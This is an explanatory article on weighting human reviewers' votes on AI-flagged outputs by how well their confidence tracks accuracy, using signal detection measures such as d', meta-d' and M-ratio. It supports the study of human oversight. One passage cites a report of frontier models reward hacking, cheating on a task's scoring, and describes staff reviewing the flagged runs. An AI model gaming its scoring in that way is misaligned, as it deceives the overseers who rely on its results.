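# Weighting human reviewers' votes on AI-flagged outputs by how well their confidence tracks their accuracy

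## Human votes on flagged outputs as a detection task

AI systems produce far more output than people can read. A common remedy is to have an automated judge, usually another AI model, flag outputs that look faulty, and then have human reviewers decide whether each flagged output is faulty. When several reviewers look at the same output, some rule has to combine their votes into one verdict. The simplest rule counts every vote equally. A more elaborate rule gives extra weight to reviewers whose confidence has been a good predictor of when they are right. The mathematics for this weighting comes from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether something is present.

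Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, provide a realistic pool of flagged outputs. They had one language model answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines and a cheaper model check the claims in its answers against the guideline text. The checker flagged 606 claims, counting repeats across runs and set-ups. The authors audited all 606 by hand and found 284 to be false, and a practising internist confirmed the errors.

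Suppose a hospital gives this audit to three reviewers. One claim states that a treatment "is recommended", and the checker flagged it because the guideline uses the weaker wording "should be considered". Ada votes "faulty" with 95% confidence, while Ben and Carla vote "sound" with 75% and 65% confidence. A simple majority vote finds the claim sound, two to one. A confidence-weighted majority vote multiplies each vote by the log odds of its stated confidence (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). It finds the claim faulty, because Ada's vote has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, while Ben's and Carla's weights add up to 1.72. Whether this reversal is an improvement depends on how well Ada's stated confidence tracks her accuracy.

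Weighting votes can change a verdict only when reviewers disagree. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect research-integrity norms, three reviewers independently labelled 997 responses and all agreed on 88.3% of them, so reweighting could change at most about 117 verdicts. Those responses were sampled from the whole test, whereas flagged outputs probably include more hard cases and divide reviewers more often.

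### Hits, false alarms and two bell curves

A reviewer who inspects an output has some internal evidence that it is faulty, ranging from faint doubt to near certainty. Faulty outputs produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. Signal detection theory models this evidence as two overlapping bell curves of equal spread, one for sound outputs and one, further to the right, for faulty outputs. The reviewer sets a threshold and votes "faulty" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

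Two numbers describe such a reviewer. Type-1 sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer with a positive c wants strong evidence before voting "faulty", while one with a negative c leans towards that vote.

We can infer the curves from votes, though we cannot observe them directly. Suppose Ada has reviewed 100 flagged outputs and a specialist has since established which were faulty.

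| | Ada votes "faulty" | Ada votes "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty outputs | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) |
| 50 sound outputs | 15 (false alarms) | 35 (correct rejections) |

Her hit rate H is 40/50 = 0.80 and her false-alarm rate FA is 15/50 = 0.30. Let z(p) stand for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If the peaks lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2 and the threshold at c, then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives the standard formulas, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply to people checking AI-assisted work:

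d' = z(H) − z(FA) = 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)] = −½ (0.84 − 0.52) = −0.16

Ada separates faulty outputs from sound ones moderately well and leans slightly towards voting "faulty". On the same outputs, Carla votes "faulty" on 29 of the faulty ones and 6 of the sound ones. Her d' is 1.38, so she separates the two about as well as Ada does, but her c of 0.49 means she needs stronger evidence than Ada before she votes "faulty".

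The formulas fail when a reviewer catches everything, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds one half to the count of hits or false alarms and one to the total it comes from. The correction barely changes Ada's d', which falls to 1.33, but it has a large effect at the extremes. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 spotted every artificial portrait, and its d' was 5.50 without the correction and 3.41 with it.

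A hit rate alone makes reviewers who readily call outputs faulty look more accurate than they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers of recommendations, describes a 99% hit rate alongside a 58% false-alarm rate. Those figures imply a d' of 2.12, well above Ada's, and a c of −1.26. In a pool that is half faulty, this overseer would still judge only about 70% of outputs correctly, against Ada's 75%, because its low threshold leads it to call too many sound outputs faulty. With its threshold at the midpoint, it would judge about 86% correctly.

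### Being right and knowing it

A reviewer's vote on whether an output is faulty is what psychologists call a type-1 judgment. Their confidence rating is a type-2 judgment, which is about whether that vote is correct. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes them using two tables. The type-1 table, like Ada's above, compares votes with whether each output is actually faulty, while the type-2 table compares high and low confidence with whether the votes were correct.

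Ben has the same type-1 record as Ada, 40 hits and 15 false alarms, so each is right on 75 outputs out of 100. Ben reports 75% confidence every time, while Ada reports 95% when she feels sure and 85% when she does not.

| | Ada at 95% | Ada at 85% | Ben at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct votes | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Incorrect votes | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Share correct | 82% | 67% | 75% |

Ben is perfectly calibrated because he states 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time. Ada is poorly calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 90.5%. But her confidence helps distinguish her correct votes from her incorrect ones, while Ben's does not. She gives the higher rating to 60% of her correct votes and 40% of her incorrect ones. If we plot the first share against the second and join that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area under the line is 0.60, which is her type-2 AUC. Ben's is 0.5, which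 means his confidence carries no information about which of his votes are correct.

Fleming and Lau give a starker example of the same distinction. A person who is right 60% of the time states 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. She is badly overconfident, but her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors.

The two defects affect a panel very differently because one is easy to repair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on AI advisers that shares its short title with the overseer experiment, points out that simple rescaling can often fix calibration afterward, whereas poor sensitivity usually requires changing the model itself. The same arithmetic works for people. Anyone who knows Ada's record can read her 95% as 82% and her 85% as 67%. Rescaling doesn't help with Ben because he uses one number for everything.

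The translation changes the hospital's verdict. Ada's actual record of 45 right to 10 wrong makes her vote on the treatment claim worth ln(4.5) = 1.50 instead of 2.94. If Carla's 65% is accurate, her vote and Ben's still add up to 1.72, which now outweighs Ada's, so the verdict returns to "sound". This example needs only calibration, but it is harder to determine how much more a panel gains from knowing a reviewer's type-2 sensitivity, partly because type-2 AUC itself rises with d'. Researchers devised meta-d', a measure of confidence on the same scale as d', to address this problem.

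Reviewers' confidence may be informative here because flagged outputs differ so much in difficulty. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewing runs flagged for cheating on a task's scoring. Some cases were easy because the model spelled out its plan, while others required familiarity with the task and a close reading of the code. A reviewer who can tell easy cases from hard ones can give a confidence rating that adds information to the vote. The variation in difficulty also makes it harder to measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, because Fleming and Lau's methods assume roughly constant difficulty.

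### What flagging does to the pool

Flagging raises the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer sees. In the cardiology study, 47% of flagged claims were false. The checker accepted another 14,274 claims. From the internist's blind review of 100 of these, Masimov and colleagues estimated an error rate of 3.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. About 5% of all claims, flagged and accepted, were therefore false (between 2.5% and 8.4%, given that interval). A flag multiplied the odds that a claim was false by about 17.

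Error rates differ in other pools. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human experts checked data that an AI had extracted from clinical trial documents. They upheld 35 of the 40 items on which the AI had least confidence, so only one in eight was wrong. The choice of judge also matters. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five AI judges looked for invented content in the answers of two versions of a dental hygiene coach, and their flag rates ranged from 3.5% to 39% across judges and versions.

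The share of faulty outputs has no direct effect on d', because the hit rate is calculated only from faulty outputs and the false-alarm rate only from sound ones. The share does change how often a "faulty" vote is right. In a pool that is half faulty, Ada's "faulty" votes are right 40 times in 55, or 73% of the time. With the same d' and c in a pool where one output in eight is faulty, they are right only 28% of the time. If she reported 73% confidence in these votes in both pools, she would be accurate in the first and far too confident in the second.

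An ideal reviewer would adjust. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models that sort AI-written from human texts, states the rule: when the share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the log odds for every single text should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The threshold should move too. Peh and colleagues give the best one as a likelihood ratio, the point at which the evidence is β times as probable from a faulty output as from a sound one:

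β = (share sound / share faulty) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With equal-spread curves, the matching criterion is c = ln β / d'. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer with Ada's d' should set c at about 2.2 for the unfiltered cardiology claims and about 0.1 for the flagged ones. At 2.2 she would catch only 7% of the false claims, which is a fair reason to have the AI filter first. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion in the flagged pool drops to −0.7.

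Flagging also selects for sound outputs that look wrong in some way. Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, repeat the checks with the same instructions and guideline passages. It flagged 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted (under 4%), and 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had flagged even though they agreed with the guideline (48%). Human specialists may be harder to mislead than a second model reading the same passages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a d' measured on ordinary outputs would overstate a reviewer's d' on flagged ones. The false claims were often subtle too. Of the distinct errors, 42% were shifted numerical thresholds, and only 10% attributed to the guideline something it did not contain.

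The people who set the AI's threshold for flagging outputs also shape the reviewers' task. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed factories, flight decks and power plants where an automatic alarm alerts a human operator. They treated the alarm and the operator as two noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually tuned the alarm to perform best by itself, but Sorkin and Woods found that this setting did not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together.

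All of these figures assume agreement on what counts as "faulty". *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced a particular false claim in some answers and counted a flag on any answer without that claim as a false alarm. Human review of 25 such false alarms found none that was clearly genuine: 22 of the answers contained another error, two were mislabelled and one was unclear. The cardiology pool also contains ambiguous cases. Besides the 284 false claims, 50 claims were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Counting both groups as faulty would raise the faulty share from 47% to 61% and turn some of a reviewer's false alarms into hits.

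Reviewers who receive only flagged outputs know the AI's verdict before they start reading, and if the screen also displays the AI's confidence, it can influence their own. By contrast, the three experts who checked an AI judge for *Contextual Candour* (2026) did not see the judge's verdicts.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a general framework for people who supervise AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective human oversight in high-risk uses, which Langer and colleagues argue depends on reliably detecting errors. Their framework separates sensitivity, how well people detect errors, from response bias, the tendency to report an error at a given level of perceived evidence. They also consider which features of the task, the system and the person affect each.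 They count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones. The theory applies easily to inaccuracy, but applying it to unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first, because otherwise there is no fact about which votes are hits.

Separating sensitivity from criterion is useful because the two problems call for different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information or more expertise, while one with a misplaced criterion may only need to know how common errors are and how serious a miss is. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) supports the idea that sensible design can help. In its two online studies, people validated information that an AI had extracted, and both the information they received beforehand and its presentation during the task changed how well they found errors.

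*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of monitoring within a broader framework, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. It also allows for oversight by teams, and one of its worked cases, on hiring, revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The measurements are also useful for testing regulatory compliance. Article 14 of the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts simple checklists with more demanding studies of whether overseers actually catch faulty outputs. Such studies would naturally produce hit and false-alarm rates.

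Sensitivity and response bias both describe the type-1 judgment, however, and neither d' nor c includes the reviewer's confidence. When a panel weights votes by confidence, it also relies on the type-2 judgment, and relies on it more for some reviewers than for others. Does weighting votes by how well each reviewer's confidence separates their right votes from their wrong ones give more accurate verdicts than a plain count, after accounting for the effort of measuring this and the AI's influence on that confidence?

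## How type-2 measures separate detection from the reliability of confidence

Ada's type-2 AUC of 0.60 comes from a single comparison, because she uses only two confidence ratings. Most rating scales have more levels, and each additional level adds a point to the curve. Suppose Carla chooses among 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. She was right on 73 of her 100 outputs (29 hits and 44 correct rejections), and her ratings fell like this:

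| | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 correct votes | 22 | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| 27 incorrect votes | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

### Drawing the type-2 curve

To draw Carla's type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, we first count only votes rated 95% as high confidence. That covers 22/73 = 0.30 of her correct votes and 3/27 = 0.11 of her incorrect ones. Counting 85% as high too raises these shares to 0.58 and 0.33, and adding 75% raises them to 0.82 and 0.63. When we plot these three pairs and join the points as we did for Ada, the area under the line is 0.66. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct vote has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

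Carla's confidence may not be more informative than Ada's. If we merge her top two ratings into one and her bottom two into another, her type-2 area falls to 0.62, close to Ada's 0.60. Type-2 areas are therefore comparable only between reviewers who use similar scales.

One older measure with worse problems is the plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, which changes with a person's general readiness to state high confidence. As *How to measure metacognition* points out, someone too modest to give a high rating will show little correlation even if they know when they are right. Such correlations have been widely used. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) cite a survey of 64 articles on metacognition (people's knowledge of their own knowledge), half of which followed a recommendation to use a correlation called gamma.

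The other measure, type-2 d', applies the ordinary d' formula to the type-2 rates, subtracting z(high confidence on incorrect votes) from z(high confidence on correct votes). The formula assumes that the evidence behind correct votes and the evidence behind incorrect votes each follow a bell curve. They cannot, because the reviewer's threshold divides each of the original curves into a correct part and an incorrect part. For example, suppose a reviewer with a d' of 1 and a c of 0 reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than a certain distance from the threshold. Her type-2 d' is 0.56 if that distance is 0.5, 0.65 if it is 1, and 0.75 if it is 2, even though she uses the same evidence each time and changes only how readily she reports high confidence. Barrett and colleagues varied the thresholds across their whole range and concluded that type-2 d' mixes type-2 sensitivity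 with response bias.

### Why the raw area misleads

The area under the type-2 curve does not have that fault, but it rises with d'. To show by how much, we need a model of where confidence comes from. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) use the simplest one in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. The reviewer sets two more thresholds on the evidence scale, one on each side of the voting threshold. She has high confidence in a "faulty" vote if the evidence is above the upper threshold, and in a "sound" vote if it is below the lower one.

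Let Φ(x) be the area of a standard bell curve to the left of x, and let k be the upper line. For "faulty" votes, the shares with high confidence are:

correct votes: Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2 − c)

incorrect votes: Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Suppose two reviewers are ideal, meaning their confidence uses all the evidence behind their votes. Both have a c of 0 and lines at +1 and −1, so the rates are the same for "faulty" and "sound" votes.

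| | d' = 1 | d' = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that are correct | 69% | 84% |
| High confidence on correct votes | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| High confidence on incorrect votes | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Type-2 AUC | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Both reviewers use all their evidence, yet their type-2 areas differ by 0.12. The weaker detector often has misleading evidence strong enough to make her confident, and many of her correct votes are lucky guesses. The better detector's mistakes mostly lie near the threshold, where she is unsure. The gap would remain with continuous ratings, which would give areas of about 0.66 and 0.80.

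Ranking these reviewers by type-2 AUC would make one appear to have better insight into her own votes, when she is only better at finding faults. Servajean and Servajean (2026) warn in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that almost all existing studies of how well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy have this problem.

The placement of the confidence lines also affects the area. Maniscalco and Lau start with the reviewer whose d' is 2 and move her lower line to −1.5 and her upper line to 0.76. She now gives high confidence sparingly to "sound" votes and freely to "faulty" ones. Across all votes, she still has high confidence in 14% of her errors, but the share of her correct votes with high confidence falls from 59% to 54%, and her area falls from 0.73 to 0.70. This happens because a "high" rating now stands for two different strengths of evidence. A panel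 avoids this loss if it reads her confidence separately for "faulty" and "sound" votes.

### Fitting meta-d'

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced meta-d' to remove these influences. The method reverses the calculation above by starting with the confidence ratings and finding the d' that an ideal reviewer would need to produce them.

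We first calculate the ordinary d' and c from the votes alone. Then we decide where the ideal reviewer would put her voting threshold. Her d' may differ from the real reviewer's, so "the same threshold" could mean several things. In Maniscalco and Lau's example, d' is 3 and c is 1, so the peaks lie at ±1.5 and the threshold is two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the upper peak. If d' shrinks to 1, the upper peak moves to 0.5. Keeping c at 1 would leave the threshold far beyond that peak, and keeping the likelihood ratio constant would move it to 3. Maniscalco and Lau instead keep the relative criterion c/d' constant, which puts the threshold at 0.33, again two thirds of the way to the peak.

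With c/d' fixed, a computer searches for the meta-d' and confidence lines that best fit the ratings. The model predicts the probability of each rating, given the output's true status and the reviewer's vote. For example, the probability of the top rating on a hit is the first formula above, with meta-d' in place of d'. The computer multiplies the logarithm of each probability by the number of times that rating occurred and sums the results. The best fit has the highest sum. A scale with four ratings requires fitting seven numbers: meta-d' and three confidence lines on each side of the threshold.

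The fit uses only probabilities given the vote, so the reviewer doesn't get credit a second time for voting correctly. The lines on the two sides can also move independently in the fit, so lopsided lines like those in the previous example don't lower meta-d'.

For Ada, d' is 1.37, c is −0.16 and c/d' is −0.12. Suppose she gives the higher confidence rating to 60% of her correct votes (24 of 40 hits and 21 of 35 correct rejections) and 40% of her errors (6 of 15 false alarms and 4 of 10 misses). The fit then gives a meta-d' of about 0.85, so her M-ratio is 0.85/1.37 = 0.62. An ideal reviewer with the same d' and c who also gave the higher rating to 40% of errors would give it to 71% of correct votes, compared with Ada's 60%.

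Meta-d' can be estimated only for reviewers who vary their confidence. Ben states 75% every time, so he has no meta-d'. His only points are the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on every type-2 curve. If he assigned two ratings at random, his meta-d' would be close to zero.

### What the ratio means

An M-ratio of 1 means that a reviewer's confidence is as informative as the evidence behind their votes allows. In *How to measure metacognition*, a ratio of 0.7 means that "30% of the sensory evidence available for the decision is lost" before it reaches the rating. Maniscalco and Lau showed one way this could happen by simulating 10 million decisions by an observer with a d' of 2. The observer voted on the original evidence but rated confidence on a copy with added noise (standard deviation 1). The fitted meta-d' was 1.07, which gives an M-ratio of 0.54. The ratio can also fall below 1 for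 other reasons, such as a reviewer's standard for "95%" drifting during the day even though she reads her own evidence clearly. Meta-d' cannot distinguish this drift from added noise.

Maniscalco and Lau also distinguish absolute type-2 sensitivity (meta-d') from relative sensitivity (meta-d'/d'). Two reviewers with a meta-d' of 1 have equally informative confidence, but if their d' values are 1 and 2, the first uses all her evidence when rating confidence and the second uses half. The ratio is useful for judging how well reviewers use their own evidence, but a panel also needs d' to determine how much it learns from a high rating.

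Ratios above 1 can also occur. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) attributes them to information that affects the confidence rating but not the vote, such as a hunch or further thought about the item. In an audit, a reviewer might vote "sound", then notice a contradictory footnote and lower her confidence without changing the vote.

A mixture of easy and hard outputs can also raise the ratio above 1. Suppose an ideal reviewer has a c of 0 and confidence lines at ±1, and her d' is 3 on half of the flagged outputs and 0 on the other half. Over the whole pool her d' is 1.15, but the formulas give a meta-d' of 1.28 and an M-ratio of 1.11. Her confidence uses the same evidence as her votes. It looks better than ideal because strong evidence mostly comes from easy outputs, where she is nearly always right, and the model doesn't account for this. M-ratios measured on flagged outputs are therefore probably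 somewhat inflated. This matters little when comparing reviewers who saw the same outputs, but it could distort a comparison between reviewers who saw different ones.

The ratio becomes erratic when d' is close to zero. When a reviewer near chance has judged 50 faulty and 50 sound outputs, her estimated d' has a standard error of about 0.25. If her true d' is 0.3 and her meta-d' is 0.2, her true M-ratio is 0.67. Estimating d' one standard error too low, at 0.05, would raise the ratio to 4, and estimating it one standard error too high, at 0.55, would lower it to 0.36. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, found a similar problem with tests in which people judge whether two photographs show the same face. On one test, most participants had ratios above 1. Matthias Guggenmos, who works on models of confidence and reviewed the paper, said he had never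 seen ratios in that range. Fitousi attributed them to the test's small number of trials.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio compresses extreme values but adds no information. Some researchers instead use the difference, meta-d' − d', which avoids dividing by a small number. Guggenmos objected in his review that this measure can penalize better detection. If two reviewers' confidence is pure noise, both have a meta-d' of zero and therefore an M-ratio of zero. But each reviewer's difference is −d', so the better detector gets the worse score. Fitousi accepted the point and removed the analyses that used the difference.

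### Borrowing strength from other reviewers

Fleming's HMeta-d, a hierarchical Bayesian model, reduces the instability by estimating all the reviewers together. It treats each reviewer's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution and estimates the individual ratios and that distribution at the same time. The fewer rated votes a reviewer has, the more their estimate moves from what their own data suggest towards the group average.

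The model uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 count as equally far from 1. Before any data are included, it assigns a 95% probability to a group average between roughly 0.14 and 7, which rules out very little. Fleming checked that these starting assumptions covered 167 earlier estimates from his laboratory. The model can also handle empty cells, such as when a reviewer never gave the top rating to a false alarm. Standard fitting often adds a small number to every cell to avoid zeros, which can bias the results when there are few votes.

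In Fleming's simulations, the hierarchical model outperformed the standard methods when data were scarce. But he designed it mainly to compare groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, whereas weighting votes requires comparing individual reviewers. With few votes per person, the model will estimate similar ratios for everyone. That is reasonable given so little data, and it prevents a lucky run from giving someone an extreme score, but it also leaves little to distinguish one reviewer from another.

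### Confidence in "faulty" and "sound" votes

Reviewing a flagged output is what psychologists call a yes/no or detection task, because the reviewer decides whether a fault is present. In a discrimination task, people choose between two things that are both present, such as a line tilted left and a line tilted right. People may find it harder to judge their own accuracy in detection tasks, because someone who answers "no" has to decide how strongly their failure to find a fault suggests that there isn't one.

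People tend to be less confident when they answer "no". In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli* (2020), 35 participants detected faint patterns in some blocks and judged their orientation in others, with about 75% accuracy in both. They gave the highest confidence rating to 46% of their "yes" answers and only 26% of their "no" answers. By itself, this is a difference in bias, which a panel can correct by rescaling the confidence ratings.

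Other experiments measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (2023), the type-2 AUC was 0.03 higher for "yes" than for "no", while the two answers in a discrimination task showed no such asymmetry. That gap is small compared with the 0.12 difference between our two ideal reviewers. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (2018) compared the same people on a visual task and a memory task. Their meta-d' for "yes" answers correlated weakly between the tasks (r = 0.24), and the correlation for "no" answers was weaker (r = 0.15) and not statistically significant. The two correlations are too close to show that "no" answers behave differently.

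Maniscalco and Lau measure the asymmetry in an individual with response-specific meta-d', which applies the same fitting procedure to the "faulty" votes and the "sound" votes separately. They simulated an observer with a d' of 2 whose confidence was noisier after one answer than after the other. The ordinary fit gave a single meta-d' of 1.17, which hid the difference, while the separate fits gave 0.77 and 1.56. The drawback is that each separate fit is based on fewer errors. Ada has only 10 incorrect "sound" votes, and Carla has only 6 incorrect "faulty" votes.

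A reviewer with good insight can still have a low meta-d' for "sound" votes if the evidence from faulty outputs varies more than the evidence from sound ones. Maniscalco and Lau simulated this case too, making the spread for one class 0.7 times the spread for the other and adding no noise to confidence. The separate fits still gave 1.05 and 2.40, against a d' of 1.7. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (2020) found such unequal spreads in a detection experiment and concluded that they could at least partly explain why confidence is less informative when people report that nothing is there. Faulty outputs probably do vary more, since the false claims in the cardiology audit ranged from slightly shifted numbers to invented recommendations. The cause makes little difference when interpreting a vote, because a confident "sound"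 is less informative than a confident "faulty" either way, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to train the reviewer.

It is also unclear which of a reviewer's votes corresponds to "absence". Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, tested whether the disadvantage extends from missing objects to missing features. In one experiment, people distinguished the letter C from the letter O. The visual system treats the gap in a C as a feature that is present, so Mazor and colleagues expected confidence to be more informative for C. Participants were faster and more confident when they answered "C", but contrary to the prediction, their type-2 AUC was 0.05 lower for C than for O.

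Checking a claim against a document is at least as ambiguous. A reviewer may vote "sound" because she found a sentence that supports the claim, and "faulty" because she searched the document and found none, which makes "faulty" the judgment of absence. The laboratory results are a good reason to fit the two kinds of vote separately when there are enough data, but they don't justify assuming in advance that "sound" votes deserve less trust.

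### Does the ratio really remove detection ability?

M-ratio is popular mainly because it is supposed to be independent of d'. Manuel Rausch, Sebastian Hellmann and colleagues object that it is independent only if confidence arises in the way the method assumes. Given an output's true status and the reviewer's vote, the fitting formulas treat the confidence rating as a new draw from bell curves that lie meta-d' apart and are cut off at the voting threshold. The rating therefore does not depend any further on the strength of the evidence that produced the vote, which is an odd assumption about a reviewer reporting how sure she feels about a claim she has just read.

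If confidence works differently, M-ratio can vary with detection ability. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) reports an argument by Bang and colleagues that this happens whenever confidence has its own source of noise, independent of the noise in the evidence. For example, Maniscalco and Lau's noisy observer has a d' of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.54. A less expert reviewer whose evidence is twice as noisy would have a d' of 1. If her confidence picked up the same amount of extra noise as the observer's, her M-ratio would be about 0.75, because that extra noise is smaller relative to the noise in her evidence. She would seem to judge her own votes better only because she is worse at detection.

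The model also describes people's ratings rather poorly. Rausch compared it with nine others on 13 sets of experimental data and found its performance unsatisfactory, according to the summary of a symposium that included Meyen, Göppert and Franz (2026), in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*

In his review of Fitousi's paper, Guggenmos noted that measured M-ratios vary "surprisingly little" between people and data sets with different levels of performance. This suggests that the problem is usually small in practice, but those data come mostly from controlled laboratory tasks. The objection matters little for reviewers with similar d' values, such as Ada and Carla. When a specialist and a novice sit on the same panel, however, a higher M-ratio for the novice is weak evidence that she has better insight.

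### Modelling the noise directly

Guggenmos addresses this by estimating the extra noise directly. In his model, a person makes a decision from noisy evidence, reads out the strength of that evidence, and converts it into a confidence report. Noise can enter during the readout or the report, and four further parameters describe different kinds of over- and underconfidence. In his tests, the noise estimates were independent of how well people performed the original task, while M-ratio was not. The model would assign the same confidence noise to the expert and the novice in the example above.

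This approach needs more data and more assumptions. Guggenmos's peer reviewers considered 1,000 trials an upper limit for typical experiments, and few auditors will check that many outputs whose status is known. The peer reviewers also asked whether the model in *Reverse engineering of metacognition* is too flexible, since several versions with different internal steps fitted the data about equally well. The model also takes as an input the strength of each stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. Nobody has a comparable scale for how visibly faulty a medical claim is, so an auditor would have to treat all flagged outputs as equally difficult or find a substitute. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) presents another process model. It compares people's confidence with that of an ideal observer and, as its name suggests, allows for information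 that improves confidence as well as noise that degrades it.

### Counting the information in a rating

Information theory avoids bell curves altogether. Peter Dayan's measure, meta-I, is the amount by which a confidence rating reduces our uncertainty about whether a vote is correct:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Ada is right on 75% of her outputs, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether each vote is right. Learning her confidence rating reduces this to 0.789 bits on average, so her meta-I is 0.022 bits. Ben's meta-I is zero, and unlike meta-d' it is well defined for him. Carla's is 0.048 bits, though again part of her advantage comes from using four ratings instead of two.

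Fitousi added three related measures. Two of them, meta-KL and meta-J, compare how the ratings are distributed on correct and incorrect votes, and they grow as the distributions separate. Both become infinite if some rating occurs on correct votes but never on incorrect ones, which happens easily in small samples. The third, meta-U, is the information that confidence and vote share once we know the output's true status. It has a more serious flaw for a panel, because it can be as high as possible when confidence adds nothing to the vote. This happens with a reviewer who always states 90% when she votes "faulty" and 70% when she votes "sound", since her confidence and vote determine each other exactly. The experiments on detection show that people tend towards this pattern.

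Fitousi found that the information measures agreed with one another and with M-ratio on the face-matching tests, but measures can agree and still depend on detection ability. Guggenmos criticized the information measures for this dependence in his review, and it appears in our two ideal reviewers. Neither wastes evidence, yet meta-I is 0.036 bits for the reviewer with a d' of 1 and 0.085 bits for the reviewer with a d' of 2. Fitousi conceded that the measures might depend on performance, but defended them partly because they extend to tasks with more than two answers, which would suit a panel that can also vote "unclear".

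Meyen and colleagues try to remove the dependence by calculating the highest and lowest amounts of information possible at a given accuracy. Their measure is 1 at the upper limit and 0 at the lower. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, confidence is most informative if half her votes are certain to be right, the other half are coin flips, and she knows which are which. Her meta-I would then be 0.311 bits. Ada's meta-I of 0.022 bits is 7% of that, far below her M-ratio of 0.62.

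The two figures differ so much because they use different ideals. M-ratio compares Ada with someone who makes full use of evidence from overlapping bell curves, where cases range gradually from clear to doubtful. The information limit allows any pattern of evidence, including one where every case is either a certainty or a guess. Our two ideal reviewers reach only 13% and 27% of their own information limits, so a low score may reflect the outputs more than the reviewer. Meyen and colleagues acknowledge that information measures are hard to interpret.

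No measure is clearly the best yet. Dobromir Rahnev tested 17 measures on real data and ranked M-ratio first, despite its poor reliability, but he did not include the information-theoretic measures. Knecht, Franz and Meyen (2026), in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, set out to apply the same tests to those measures.

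## Turning a type-2 measure into a vote weight

A type-2 measure describes a reviewer, while a vote weight applies to a single vote. The simplest way to connect them is to work out how much each vote should count on a panel whose members give no confidence ratings, and then add the ratings.

### Weights from known accuracy

Suppose half of the flagged outputs are faulty, and a reviewer is right with probability p whichever kind she sees. She votes "faulty" with probability p when the output is faulty and 1 − p when it is sound. By Bayes' rule, her "faulty" vote multiplies the odds that the output is faulty by p/(1 − p), and her "sound" vote divides the odds by the same amount. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the panel can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

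w = ln(p / (1 − p))

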